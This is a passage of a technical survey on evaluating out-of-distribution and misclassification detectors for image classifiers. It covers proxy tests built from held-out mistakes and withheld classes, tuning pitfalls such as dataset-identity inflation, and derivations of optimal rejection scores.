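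Let e be the classifier's error rate on ID inputs and A the misclassification AUROC of a score. Splitting the ID inputs into correct predictions and mistakes, as before, gives

OOD AUROC = (1 − e)·P(OOD above correct) + e·P(OOD above mistake),

where "above" means having a higher score.

Now suppose that OOD inputs have exactly the same distribution of scores as mistakes. The first probability is then A. The second is 1/2, because it compares two independent draws from one distribution. This gives

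OOD AUROC = (1 − e)A + e/2.

With e = 0.2 and A = 0.9, the OOD AUROC is 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82. It is lower than A only because the negatives in the OOD test include ID mistakes. Even with A = 1, it would be only 1 − e/2 = 0.9, so a higher AUROC on real OOD inputs would show that their scores are distributed differently from those of mistakes.

For a given classifier, e is fixed, so the formula keeps scores in the same order. If the assumption holds for every candidate score, the score that best detects mistakes also best detects OOD inputs.

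The assumption also implies that the same threshold minimizes detection error in the OOD test and the misclassification test. Detection error is lowest where the score densities of the negatives and the positives cross. Let c(s) be the density of correct predictions at score s and m(s) that of mistakes. In the misclassification test, the densities cross where c(s) = m(s). In the OOD test, the negatives have density (1 − e)c(s) + e·m(s) and the positives have density m(s), and these are equal exactly when c(s) = m(s).

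If mistakes had been exact stand-ins for OOD inputs, DeVries and Taylor would have found the same threshold from mistakes as from OOD images, apart from sampling error. The threshold from mistakes was more cautious every time, which suggests that their OOD images tended to score higher than mistakes. The caution therefore came from their choice of OOD images and is not a general property of the method. If OOD inputs tend to score lower than mistakes, as some near-OOD inputs may, the same procedure will set a threshold that is too lax.

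### How wrong the formula can be

For any score s, let h(s) be the share of ID inputs that score below s, with ties counting one half. The OOD AUROC is the average of h over OOD inputs. The quantity (1 − e)A + e/2 is the average of h over mistakes. Since h always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under two distributions can differ by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of scores. Hence

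|OOD AUROC − (1 − e)A − e/2| ≤ TV(OOD scores, mistake scores).

If the distance were 0.1, the AUROC in the example would lie between 0.72 and 0.92, which is a wide range for choosing between scores. A second score with A = 0.88 has a predicted OOD AUROC of 0.804, 0.016 below the first. The bound guarantees their order only if the two scores' distances sum to less than 0.016.

Held-out ID data cannot be used to measure how far the score distribution of OOD inputs is from that of the mistakes. If OOD inputs scored exactly like correct predictions instead of like mistakes, the OOD AUROC would be 0.42 instead of 0.82, but the held-out inputs, labels and scores would be the same. A developer with real OOD inputs could measure the distance, but could also use them to estimate the AUROC directly.

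*A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) tested 20 detection methods on OOD data and found that most confuse misclassified ID images with OOD inputs. This suggests that P(OOD above mistake) is often not far from the 1/2 that the formula assumes. But even a value of exactly 1/2 would not mean that the score distributions of OOD inputs and mistakes were equal. If half of the OOD inputs scored above every mistake and the other half scored below every mistake, the probability would be 1/2 and the total variation distance would be 1.

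Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that the ranking of two detection scores depended on whether the classifier's ID mistakes counted as positives. They collected 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's thousand and averaged their results over 13 networks. The maximum logit separated these images from ImageNet images slightly better than maximum softmax probability did, with an AUROC of 80.5% against 79.8%. When ID mistakes were counted as positives along with the OOD images, maximum softmax probability did better, with 86.9% against 84.1%.

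The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically. The maximum logit gave lower uncertainty to ID mistakes, which raises P(OOD above mistake) and lowers A. A developer who had only held-out mistakes would have seen the drop in A but not the rise in P(OOD above mistake). *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) likewise found that several OOD detection methods made the scores of right and wrong ID predictions overlap more.

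### Few mistakes and wrong labels

An accurate classifier leaves few mistakes to test on. When correct predictions greatly outnumber mistakes, a standard approximation for the standard error of a misclassification AUROC A measured on m mistakes is

A·√((1 − A) / ((1 + A)m)).

With A = 0.9, the standard error is about 0.046 for 20 mistakes and 0.009 for 500, so the usual 95% intervals are about 0.81 to 0.99 and 0.88 to 0.92. Two scores tested on the same inputs share part of this error, so a developer can often compare them more precisely than these intervals suggest. Still, a classifier with a 2% error rate needs 25,000 held-out inputs to produce 500 mistakes.

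Some apparent mistakes are labelling errors. If someone labelled a photograph of a dog "cat" and the classifier predicts "dog", the test counts a correct prediction as a mistake. If a classifier is really wrong on 4% of inputs and 1% of the labels are wrong at random, about one in five of its apparent mistakes is a correct prediction with a wrong label. These inputs score like other correct predictions, so they reduce a true AUROC of 0.9 to about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If the classifier is really wrong on only 1% of inputs, about half of its apparent mistakes are labelling errors, and the AUROC falls to about 0.7. Real labelling errors may reduce the AUROC less, since people are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images, which tend to get high uncertainty scores.

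Automatic methods for removing mislabelled examples may also remove hard examples that are correctly labelled. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) examined this on imbalanced datasets, using rare classes as a proxy for hard examples. Uncalibrated detectors tended to rate examples from rare classes as less trustworthy, while calibrated detectors did not. Filtering also risks circularity. If a developer deletes every example on which the classifier confidently disagrees with the label, this also removes the classifier's genuine mistakes with low uncertainty scores. The uncertainty score's AUROC then rises because the score was, in effect, used to select the test set.

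### Whether correctness is the real target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a detector's purpose is to stop wrong predictions and that OOD detection is a substitute for this task. They propose labelling every test input, including those from outside the training distribution, by whether the classifier gets it right. On this view, a held-out mistake is an example of what the detector should catch, rather than a stand-in for an OOD input.

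One of their arguments is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any line between ID and OOD along that scale would be arbitrary, but one can always check whether a prediction matches the label.

They also simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. In 18 experiments with new classes, the median share of wrong predictions it caught was below 93%. The rest were ID mistakes, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. This share depends heavily on the proportion of test inputs that are OOD. If 1% of inputs were OOD and the classifier got 5% of ID inputs wrong, a perfect OOD detector would catch only about 17% of all wrong predictions.

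The argument also affects how to build detectors. Many detectors learn what normal features look like from the training set, which usually includes a few examples the network still misclassifies. Guérin and colleagues removed these examples before fitting a detector that draws boxes around the training features. The share of wrong predictions the detector caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, and its precision stayed at 68%.

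Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, reach the same labelling rule by comparing classifiers. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, a standard ResNet-50 was right 36.2% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, was right 60.6% of the time. Rejecting all such images would discard many correct predictions and accepting them all would let many errors through, so which images a detector should reject depends on the classifier.

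They also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct ID predictions instead of 95% of all ID inputs. This requires only labels for the held-out data. Mistakes usually score higher than correct predictions, so the new threshold is stricter. For every score they tried, it reduced the share of new-class images accepted. The false-alarm rate rises above 5%, but the classifier gets many of the additional flagged ID inputs wrong.

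More recent work has the same goal. *TrustLoRA* (2025) aims to accept only correctly classified inputs from known classes, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating a system on ID and OOD inputs together.

When the OOD inputs come from new classes, the classifier gets every one of them wrong, because it can't predict a class it wasn't trained on. The two sides therefore disagree only about the ID mistakes. Under covariate shift, however, the classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input, possibly by luck.

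*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) gives the reason for this worry, which is that without further assumptions, a network's outputs on OOD inputs can be arbitrarily bad. A reliable system should therefore check whether it can process an input before using the prediction. Valdenegro-Toro goes further, claiming that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. Taken literally, this claim is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 60.6% on artistic renditions, although CLIP's training data is very diverse and may have included similar pictures. It is more defensible to claim that a model's predictions outside its training set are not guaranteed to stay correct.

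Lucky guesses matter most when there are few classes. A classifier that guesses between two classes is right half the time, so labelling by correctness would count half of its guesses on unfamiliar inputs as predictions to accept. With a thousand classes, it would count almost none of them.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found that some correct diagnoses were doubtful because the classifier got them right only when the image contained an artefact. They trained classifiers on skin images without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested them on 478 images with these artefacts, before and after editing the artefacts out.

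Rejecting images with a low maximum softmax probability made the remaining diagnoses more accurate. But among images with artefacts, the share diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact was larger after this filter than before it. A test based on correctness counts accepting these images as a success. This is misleading if, say, the artefact is a ruler and another hospital uses rulers for different kinds of cases, because the diagnoses that depended on the ruler may then be wrong. Unlike the effect of random guesses, this problem does not average out in a larger test set from the same hospital.

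Guérin has since co-authored a proposal that keeps both kinds of check. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) consider a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They judge any detector that reads the network's features or outputs by whether it catches wrong predictions. A separate detector compares properties of the image, such as brightness, with the training data. Another uses position and attitude to check that the aircraft is within the approach path the system was designed for. Outside that path, the system rejects the image even if the network would have found the runway.

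## Withholding whole classes from training

A held-out mistake belongs to a class the classifier has learned. To get examples from classes that are new to a classifier, a developer can remove some classes and train again:

1. Choose some of the ID classes, say 20 of 100.
2. Train a new classifier on the other 80.
3. Label examples of the 20 withheld classes OOD, and held-out examples of the other 80 classes ID.
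4. Compute the AUROC of a score on these labels, or use them to tune a detector.

The labels depend on neither the score nor the classifier's predictions. The method also supplies many positives. The new classifier was not trained on the withheld classes, so even their training images can be used, and 20 classes of CIFAR-100 provide 12,000 positives in total. However, the test evaluates only the new classifier, because the original was trained on all 100 classes.

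### Five classifiers with different gaps

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, made withheld classes part of the training itself. They divided CIFAR-100 at random into five groups of 20 classes and trained five classifiers. Each one learned to name the classes in four groups and treated the fifth group as OOD. To the usual loss on ID images they added the term

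β · max(0, m + H_ID − H_OOD),

where H_ID and H_OOD are the average entropies of the softmax output on the two kinds of image. Entropy is highest when every class gets the same probability. The term therefore rewards flat outputs on the withheld group, until H_OOD exceeds H_ID by the margin m, which they set to 0.4. Pushing the entropy up without this limit led to overfitting.

For each test image, they average the maximum softmax probability and the negative entropy over all five classifiers. Four of the five were trained on the class of any given ID image, so most of them should classify it with high confidence. All five should have low confidence on an image from a new class.

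With a DenseNet, the method lowered FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet photographs from 44.3% for ODIN to 20.5%. On images of uniform random noise, it raised FPR95 from 0.5% to 79.7%, so training these classifiers to detect unfamiliar photographs evidently did not enable them to detect noise. The result on noise also varied a lot with the random grouping. Over five groupings, FPR95 had a mean of 39% and a standard deviation of 19 points, compared with 27% and 4 points on Tiny ImageNet.

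When Vyas and colleagues gave the withheld images an extra class label instead of using the entropy term, FPR95 on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, rose from 23.0% to 84.1%, and accuracy on ID images fell from 80% to 54%. In a separate comparison, they spread similar classes across the five groups by hand, and FPR95 rose to 40.2%. Each withheld class then resembled some of the ID classes, so the classifiers may have learned fine distinctions that were of little use for detecting scenes.

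The method still needed an external OOD set, because its settings and the version of each classifier to keep were chosen using iSUN, which these comparisons also used for testing.

### Tuning a detector with withheld classes

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, remove that need. They leave the deployed network as it is and use withheld classes only to choose the detector's settings φ. For example, a detector called ReAct cuts off unusually large activations in the network's last hidden layer, and someone has to choose the cut-off. The method has six steps:

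1. Pick M classes at random and train a network of the deployed architecture on the remaining classes.
2. Repeat this for N random picks.
3. For each network, draw S tuning sets with equal numbers of ID and withheld-class examples.
4. Search for the settings φ with the highest average AUROC,

   A(φ, M) = (1/NS) Σ_i Σ_j AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j).

5. Do this for several values of M, draw fresh tuning sets, and keep the M whose best settings have the highest A.
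6. Use those settings on the original network.

The search in step 4 is a Bayesian optimization, which models how AUROC depends on the settings and uses that model to choose which settings to try next. Averaging over N picks matters because a single pick might contain unusually easy classes. As printed, the algorithm draws its ID examples from the same data that trained each network. Held-out examples would be safer, as in any OOD test.

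Step 5 is harder to justify. Each value of M has its own networks and withheld classes, so the comparison may favour whichever value produced the easiest test. The fresh tuning sets contain new examples but no new classes. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Mondal and colleagues tried withholding 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes. For three of the five detectors, their main results match the 10-class run, whose average AUROC on real OOD sets was the lowest or tied for lowest. The best value of M would have added about 0.9 points in each case.

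### Withheld classes against other tuning data

Mondal and colleagues compared withholding classes with two other ways to tune without collecting OOD data. One uses images of Gaussian noise, and the other uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to ID images that raise the classifier's loss. The table shows how often withholding classes gave the highest AUROC of the three across 27 combinations of network and test set.

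| Detector | Settings to tune | Wins for withheld classes, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 13 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 15 |
| VRA | 3 | 17 |
| PLF | 7 | 22 |

VRA and PLF reshape activations with piecewise linear functions, which have more hyperparameters and so can more easily overfit the data used for tuning. When PLF was used to distinguish CIFAR-100 from handwritten digits, its AUROC was 51.8% after tuning on noise, 76.6% after tuning on perturbed images and 78.7% after tuning on withheld classes. For methods with one hyperparameter, many of the gains from tuning on withheld classes are tiny. With the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, withheld classes gave the best results on all six test sets, but by less than 0.1 points.

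The comparison with external OOD data is less favourable. The next table shows how much AUROC changes, in percentage points, when withheld classes replace OpenOOD's tuning set.

| Test sets | ReAct | ASH | Nearest neighbour | VRA | PLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | +0.42 | +2.72 | −0.14 | −1.51 | −2.99 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | +0.55 | +2.22 | −0.19 | −0.51 | −2.03 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | −0.25 | +0.19 | −0.27 | −0.57 | +0.11 |
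| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | +0.37 | −1.25 | +0.04 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-200, near-OOD | +0.63 | −0.43 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.46 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | −1.42 | −1.21 | −1.67 | −0.97 | −3.27 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.38 | −2.46 | +1.26 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | −1.03 | −0.48 | −0.25 | −3.04 | −3.37 |

Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable. On the two ImageNet datasets, however, withheld classes did as well or slightly better in eight of ten near-OOD comparisons and worse in all ten far-OOD comparisons.

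Part of the far-OOD loss reflects an advantage for the external set, because OpenOOD tunes its ImageNet detectors on part of OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets. This advantage can't explain the whole loss for PLF on ImageNet, where even a perfect score on OpenImage-O would have raised the far-OOD average by only 3.0 points, less than the 3.4-point gap.

The choice of tuning data can also change which detector looks best. Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on each of OpenOOD's candidate tuning sets, and FPR95 varied enough to change the detectors' ranking. They show this variation as error bars on a chart but do not count the reversals. By AUROC on near-OOD images for ImageNet, VRA ranked second of the five detectors and PLF fourth after external tuning, but PLF ranked second and VRA fourth after tuning on withheld classes.

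### Cross-validation by class

*DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues, 2025) addresses how a detector's test results can depend on the way the data happen to be split. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into several folds and tests on each in turn, training on the rest. This is a problem for detectors that train on OOD examples, a practice called outlier exposure, because images of one OOD class can fall into both the training folds and the test fold. That class is then no longer new to the detector.

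Their dual scheme divides ID data by example, so every fold contains examples from every ID class. It divides OOD data by class, so all images of an OOD class go into the same fold.

Some datasets also arrange their classes in a hierarchy, such as CIFAR-100, which has 20 superclasses of five classes each. For these, the scheme takes some OOD classes from every superclass and spreads them over the folds. A classifier of dog breeds should be tested on breeds it wasn't trained on as well as on birds, which are much easier to reject. Each fold should also include every subclass of the ID classes. If the class is "dog" and the training folds contain no Shih Tzus, the detector may flag a Shih Tzu even though it is ID.

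To test the scheme, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues compared eight detectors on 11 pairs of ID and OOD data. They used the average of 100 random splits as the reference and ran the cross-validation ten times. When two detectors differed significantly in the reference, the difference also appeared in an average of 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs, depending on the metric and the significance level. When the reference showed no significant difference, one appeared in an average of 0.5 to 2.1 runs. Cross-validation gives much the same comparisons as many more random splits of the same datasets. The reference contains no OOD inputs from other sources, so these results don't show whether the comparisons would hold for such inputs.

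The researchers also tested whether each detector's results in each run differed from its reference results. Of the 400 comparisons across five metrics, only one was significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the test was probably too insensitive to detect differences of a realistic size.

In ten of the 11 pairs, the OOD classes come from a separate dataset. In the other pair, they are CIFAR-100 classes withheld from training. The table shows the percentage of OOD images that the Mahalanobis score detected at a 5% false-alarm rate when the ID data came from CIFAR-100.

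| OOD images | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 100 |
| Handwritten letters | 25 | 99 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 46 | 100 |
| Textures | 75 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41 | 29 |
| Withheld CIFAR-100 classes | 40 | 41 |

In every row, outlier exposure used different OOD classes from the test. In each of the first four rows, though, both sets of classes came from a single dataset whose images all look unlike CIFAR-100. Keeping the classes apart did not prevent the detector from learning what the whole OOD dataset looks like. For example, a network trained to give low confidence on pictures of the digits 0 to 7 will probably give low confidence on an 8 as well. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same collection of small web images, so the detector could not rely on such a difference in the last two rows, where outlier exposure improved detection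 very little or made it worse.

### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* proposed OD-test, an early protocol designed to expose this problem. It takes ID data from one dataset, OOD images for tuning from a second, and OOD images for testing from a third. A network trained to separate the first two datasets was almost perfect on new images from both, but its accuracy on the third averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Across 308 combinations of datasets, the detectors with the most freedom to fit the tuning data tended to lose the most accuracy. The best detector, ODIN, averaged below 80%. These results are old, but the gap between the two kinds of test remains.

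Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured that gap on 11 ImageNet networks and on six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted detectors either on images from an OOD dataset t or on all the OOD datasets except t, then tested both on the same held-out images from t. They call the difference in AUROC, averaged over datasets, the inflation. As a reference, they used a score with nothing to tune, which combines the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all class means.

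| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for every feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, a developer who tested the last detector on held-out images from the same OOD dataset would expect an AUROC of 94.5%, but on a new OOD dataset the detector would do worse than the score that requires no fitting. The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold, with FPR95 on ImageNet rising from 5.0% on the same OOD dataset to 35.3% on a new one.

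This is not ordinary overfitting, since the test images were new in both cases. The number of fitted parameters also explains little of it. When Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary measures but replaced the 13 weights with networks of up to about 540,000 parameters, AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4% on the same dataset and fell from 90.2% to 89.8% on a new one.

The inflation depended more on whether the detector could tell which ID class an input was near. A detector can infer this from the input's distances to all the class means. For example, images from one OOD dataset may often lie close to "bus", and a detector can learn to flag inputs near "bus" without learning anything about other datasets. Sorting the distances by size keeps their values but hides which class each belongs to, and it reduced the inflation from 8.3 to 3.1 points on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 points on CIFAR-100.

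For a linear score, Lee and Kang derive the inflation from geometry. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the mean of the ID data to the mean of dataset t, measured in units that account for the spread of the features. A detector fitted on t points along Δ_t and separates the two groups by the full length ‖Δ_t‖. A detector fitted on the other datasets points along their average displacement, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t, so it achieves only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. The loss is

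‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t).

If the length is 2 and both groups are Gaussian with the same spread, the AUROC is 0.92. On a new dataset, it would be about 0.90 with a cosine of 0.9 and 0.71 with a cosine of 0.4. In the experiments, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. Over 274 combinations of network and input type, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97.

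The common practice of tuning a single constant on the one OOD dataset that OpenOOD sets aside for this purpose did not measurably inflate results on either benchmark. For detectors with one setting, tuning on external data is therefore a reasonable alternative to withholding classes.

When classes are withheld, a detector can't succeed by recognising which dataset an example comes from, because the ID and OOD examples come from the same one. It may instead learn to recognise the particular classes withheld, so Mondal and colleagues average over many random picks. Lee and Kang tried their construction on CIFAR-100 to choose a single constant. That constant performed worse than the untuned reference, but the one chosen with the external tuning set also fell short, by 0.1 points. The chosen constant also varied tenfold between splits of the classes, which is more worrying.

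### From the retrained networks to the deployed one

The method assumes that settings tuned on the retrained networks also suit the deployed one. Withholding more classes provides more varied out-of-distribution examples but makes the retrained networks less similar to the deployed one. Mondal and colleagues withheld up to five of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a network trained on only half the classes may learn quite different features from one trained on all ten.

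Some settings transfer between networks better than others. ReAct's cut-off is an activation value, so it may be wrong for a network with larger activations. VRA and PLF place their breakpoints at quantiles of the ID features, which adjust to the network. Lee and Kang report that the best value of a raw constant was 0.076 for one ResNet-50 and 0.007 for another that differed only in how it was trained. When they expressed the constant relative to the typical size of the distances, they could use one value for all 11 of their ImageNet networks.

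The final threshold is less of a problem because, whatever the settings, a developer can use the deployed network to set it on held-out data from all the classes, and so control the false-alarm rate on that data. The developer can't do the same to check what share of OOD inputs the network catches, because the deployed network has no withheld classes.

Mondal and colleagues also expect withheld classes to lie close to the ID data, and hope that a detector tuned on these hard cases will handle easy ones too. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which applies the method to recognising radio transmitters by their signals, explains that the withheld data should be close because it presumably comes from the same collection process as the ID data. The far-OOD losses on ImageNet suggest that success on near-OOD inputs may not carry over to far-OOD ones.

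A detector can also do worse on other OOD inputs than on withheld classes. In Urrea-Castaño and colleagues' tests without outlier exposure, the Mahalanobis score caught 40% of images from withheld CIFAR-100 classes but only 19% of handwritten digits, although digits look nothing like CIFAR-100 images, so the 40% was not a lower limit on its detection rate. Inputs from another camera, hospital or country may differ from the ID data in ways that no class of the original dataset does, and a developer cannot learn how from ID data alone.

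The main practical drawback is retraining. The search over M required training 50 networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. Lee and Kang needed 8 minutes on one graphics card to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and 57 minutes for a larger network, so training 80 networks would take about 11 hours with the ResNet-18 and 76 hours with the larger network. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the method could require a lot of computation for large language models and for tasks that label every pixel. Vyas and colleagues suggest using three groups instead of five, or letting the classifiers share most of their parameters.

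Withholding a class requires retraining the network without it, because deleting the class from the deployed network's output leaves features that were learned from images of that class. Pre-training can also expose the network to withheld classes. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, which contains many of the same kinds of animals and objects as CIFAR-100, so the network had probably already seen some of their withheld classes.

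## The best score for each task and for both together

Testing a score on held-out mistakes or withheld classes is useful only if scores that do well there also do well on real OOD inputs. To see when this can fail, suppose a developer knows every distribution exactly and can choose any score. Two old results in statistics give the best score for each task, and these scores differ.

The best scores involve two functions of the input. The conditional risk r(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an ID input x. The likelihood ratio g(x) is the OOD density at x divided by the ID density at x, so it is high where OOD inputs are common and ID inputs are rare.

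### Two optimal rankings with one proof

For misclassification detection, the best score is the conditional risk r(x). Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, rejects the inputs with the highest conditional risk. Suppose a detector must accept 90% of ID inputs and should accept as few mistakes as possible. Let S be the 90% with the lowest risk, and let t be the highest risk in S. Any other set with the same coverage replaces part of S with an equal share of ID inputs from outside it. The removed inputs have a risk of at most t and the added ones have a risk of at least t, so the replacement cannot reduce the number of accepted mistakes. The same argument holds at every coverage, so ranking by r also gives the lowest possible AURC.

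For OOD detection, the best score is g(x), by a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose a detector may flag 5% of ID inputs and should catch as many OOD inputs as possible. The share of OOD inputs in any region R is

∫_R g(x) p_I(x) dx,

where p_I is the ID density. The detector should therefore flag the 5% of ID inputs with the highest g, along with all OOD inputs that score as high. Exchanging part of this region for another with the same share of ID inputs brings in lower values of g and cannot catch more OOD inputs. Since g is best at every false-alarm rate, no score has a higher AUROC.

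The same lemma shows that r has the highest AUROC on mistakes. If e is the overall error rate, mistakes have density r(x)p_I(x)/e and correct predictions have density (1 − r(x))p_I(x)/(1 − e). Their ratio is

[r(x) / (1 − r(x))] · [(1 − e) / e],

which rises with r(x), so ranking by r is the same as ranking by this likelihood ratio.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use this view to design scores. They treat accepting a prediction as a test between the hypotheses that it is right and that it is wrong. They prove that maximum softmax probability is optimal if it equals the probability of a correct prediction at every input. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition, because it only requires confidence to match the average accuracy over inputs with the same confidence. A classifier that is right 92% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.92 is calibrated in the ordinary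 sense, but its confidence cannot rank predictions by how likely they are to be right.

Heng and Soh's experiments also show that distances designed for OOD detection are better at finding mistakes when they separate examples the classifier got right from examples it got wrong. The usual nearest-neighbour score measures the distance to training examples of any kind, while their version compares the distances to these two groups. On ImageNet, with a CLIP network that was about 80% accurate, this reduced the AURC from 0.105 to 0.046. A similar change to the Mahalanobis score reduced it from 0.113 to 0.050.

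### An example with three regions

Suppose every input falls into one of three regions, and a score can only rank the regions. Region A holds most ID inputs, which are easy to classify. Region B holds ID inputs that could belong to either of two similar classes. Region C holds most OOD inputs and a few unusual ID inputs that the classifier classifies well.

| Region | Share of ID inputs | Error rate r | Share of OOD inputs | Likelihood ratio g |
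|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 |

From most to least suspicious, the regions are B, C, A when ranked by r and C, B, A when ranked by g.

To find the OOD AUROC of r, take an OOD input in C. It scores above the 80% of ID inputs in A and ties with the 5% in C, which gives 0.80 + 0.025 = 0.825. The corresponding figures are 0.925 for an OOD input in B and 0.40 for one in A. Weighting them by the OOD shares gives 0.79. The other AUROCs follow in the same way:

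| Ranking | AUROC on mistakes | AUROC on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| By r | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| By g | 0.81 | 0.91 |

A developer who compared the two rankings on held-out mistakes would pick r, the worse OOD detector. The formula (1 − e)A + e/2, which assumes that OOD inputs score like mistakes, would lead to the same choice. With an error rate e of 0.0785, it predicts an OOD AUROC of 0.81 for r and 0.78 for g. The prediction for g is far too low because 76% of mistakes lie in B, whereas 80% of OOD inputs lie in C. Testing on withheld classes would reveal the problem only if those classes also fell mostly in C.

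If the OOD shares of B and C are swapped, 80% of OOD inputs lie in B, and the values of g for A, B and C become 0.125, 5.3 and 2. These values are in the same order as those of r, so ranking by r is optimal for both tasks. The ID shares and error rates are unchanged, so the developer cannot tell from held-out data which of the two situations applies.

### When every OOD input counts as an error

Guérin and colleagues proposed labelling all inputs by whether the classifier gets them right. If OOD inputs come from new classes, every one of them is an error, and Chow's result carries over to the mixed population. Let p be the share of inputs that are OOD, and p_O the OOD density. At x, ID inputs contribute (1 − p)p_I(x) to the mixture and OOD inputs contribute p·p_O(x). Only ID inputs can be right, and they are right with probability 1 − r(x). Dividing by (1 − p)p_I(x) gives

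P(wrong at x) = 1 − (1 − r(x)) / (1 + p·g(x)/(1 − p)).

The exchange argument applies to this probability exactly as it did to r, so thresholding it lets through the fewest errors at every coverage. In the original three-region example, it takes these values:

| Region | No OOD inputs | 1% OOD | 10% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

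The detector should reject B first, as Chow's rule does, when 1% of inputs are OOD, but should reject C first when 10% are. The order changes at an OOD share of about 3.8%. A developer therefore needs both g and p to find the best score, but can't estimate either from held-out ID data, and p may change over time.

Heng and Soh's framework covers this case in principle, because they count every input the classifier gets wrong as "wrong", whether ID or shifted. In practice, they estimate the two densities from labelled training examples, which give no direct information about where new classes will fall.

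Covariate shift, by contrast, changes how common inputs are but not the relation between inputs and labels, so the probability of an error at x is still r(x). Chow's rule, which does not use g or p, therefore remains optimal. But r(x) is hard to estimate where the training data had few examples, because a network's confidence may be wrong there.

The formula for new classes also has a simpler form. The probability of an error exceeds a threshold t exactly when

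r(x) + (1 − t)·[p/(1 − p)]·g(x) > t.

At any one threshold, then, the best detector compares a weighted sum of r and g with a constant.

### Weighting r and g without knowing the OOD share

A similar sum is optimal for users who don't know p but can say how much they mind accepting OOD inputs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, study selective classification in the presence of OOD data. Their detector must accept at least a share φ of ID inputs. Subject to that, it should minimize

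(1 − α)·(selective risk on ID inputs) + α·(share of OOD inputs accepted),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative cost of accepting OOD inputs.

Their Theorem 1 states that the classifier that is best for ID data alone is also best when some inputs may be OOD. The classifier's labels affect only the selective risk, and the ID-optimal classifier has the lowest conditional risk at every input, so no other classifier can do better on whichever inputs the detector accepts. The possibility of OOD inputs therefore calls for more careful rejection but no change to the labels the classifier assigns.

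Theorem 2 gives the detector. For any classifier, an optimal detector thresholds

s(x) = r(x) + [αφ/(1 − α)]·g(x),

or g(x) alone if α = 1. The proof first reduces the problem to detectors that accept exactly a share φ of ID inputs. If a detector accepts more, it can turn away a random part of everything it would have accepted. This leaves the selective risk the same and cannot raise the share of OOD inputs accepted. With ID coverage fixed at φ, the quantity to minimize is

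∫ c(x)·[(1 − α)r(x)/φ + αg(x)]·p_I(x) dx,

where c(x) is the probability of accepting x. By the exchange argument, the detector should accept the inputs with the lowest values in the square brackets. Multiplying these by φ/(1 − α) gives s(x). If many inputs score exactly at the threshold, as in the three-region example, the detector may have to accept a random fraction of them to reach φ.

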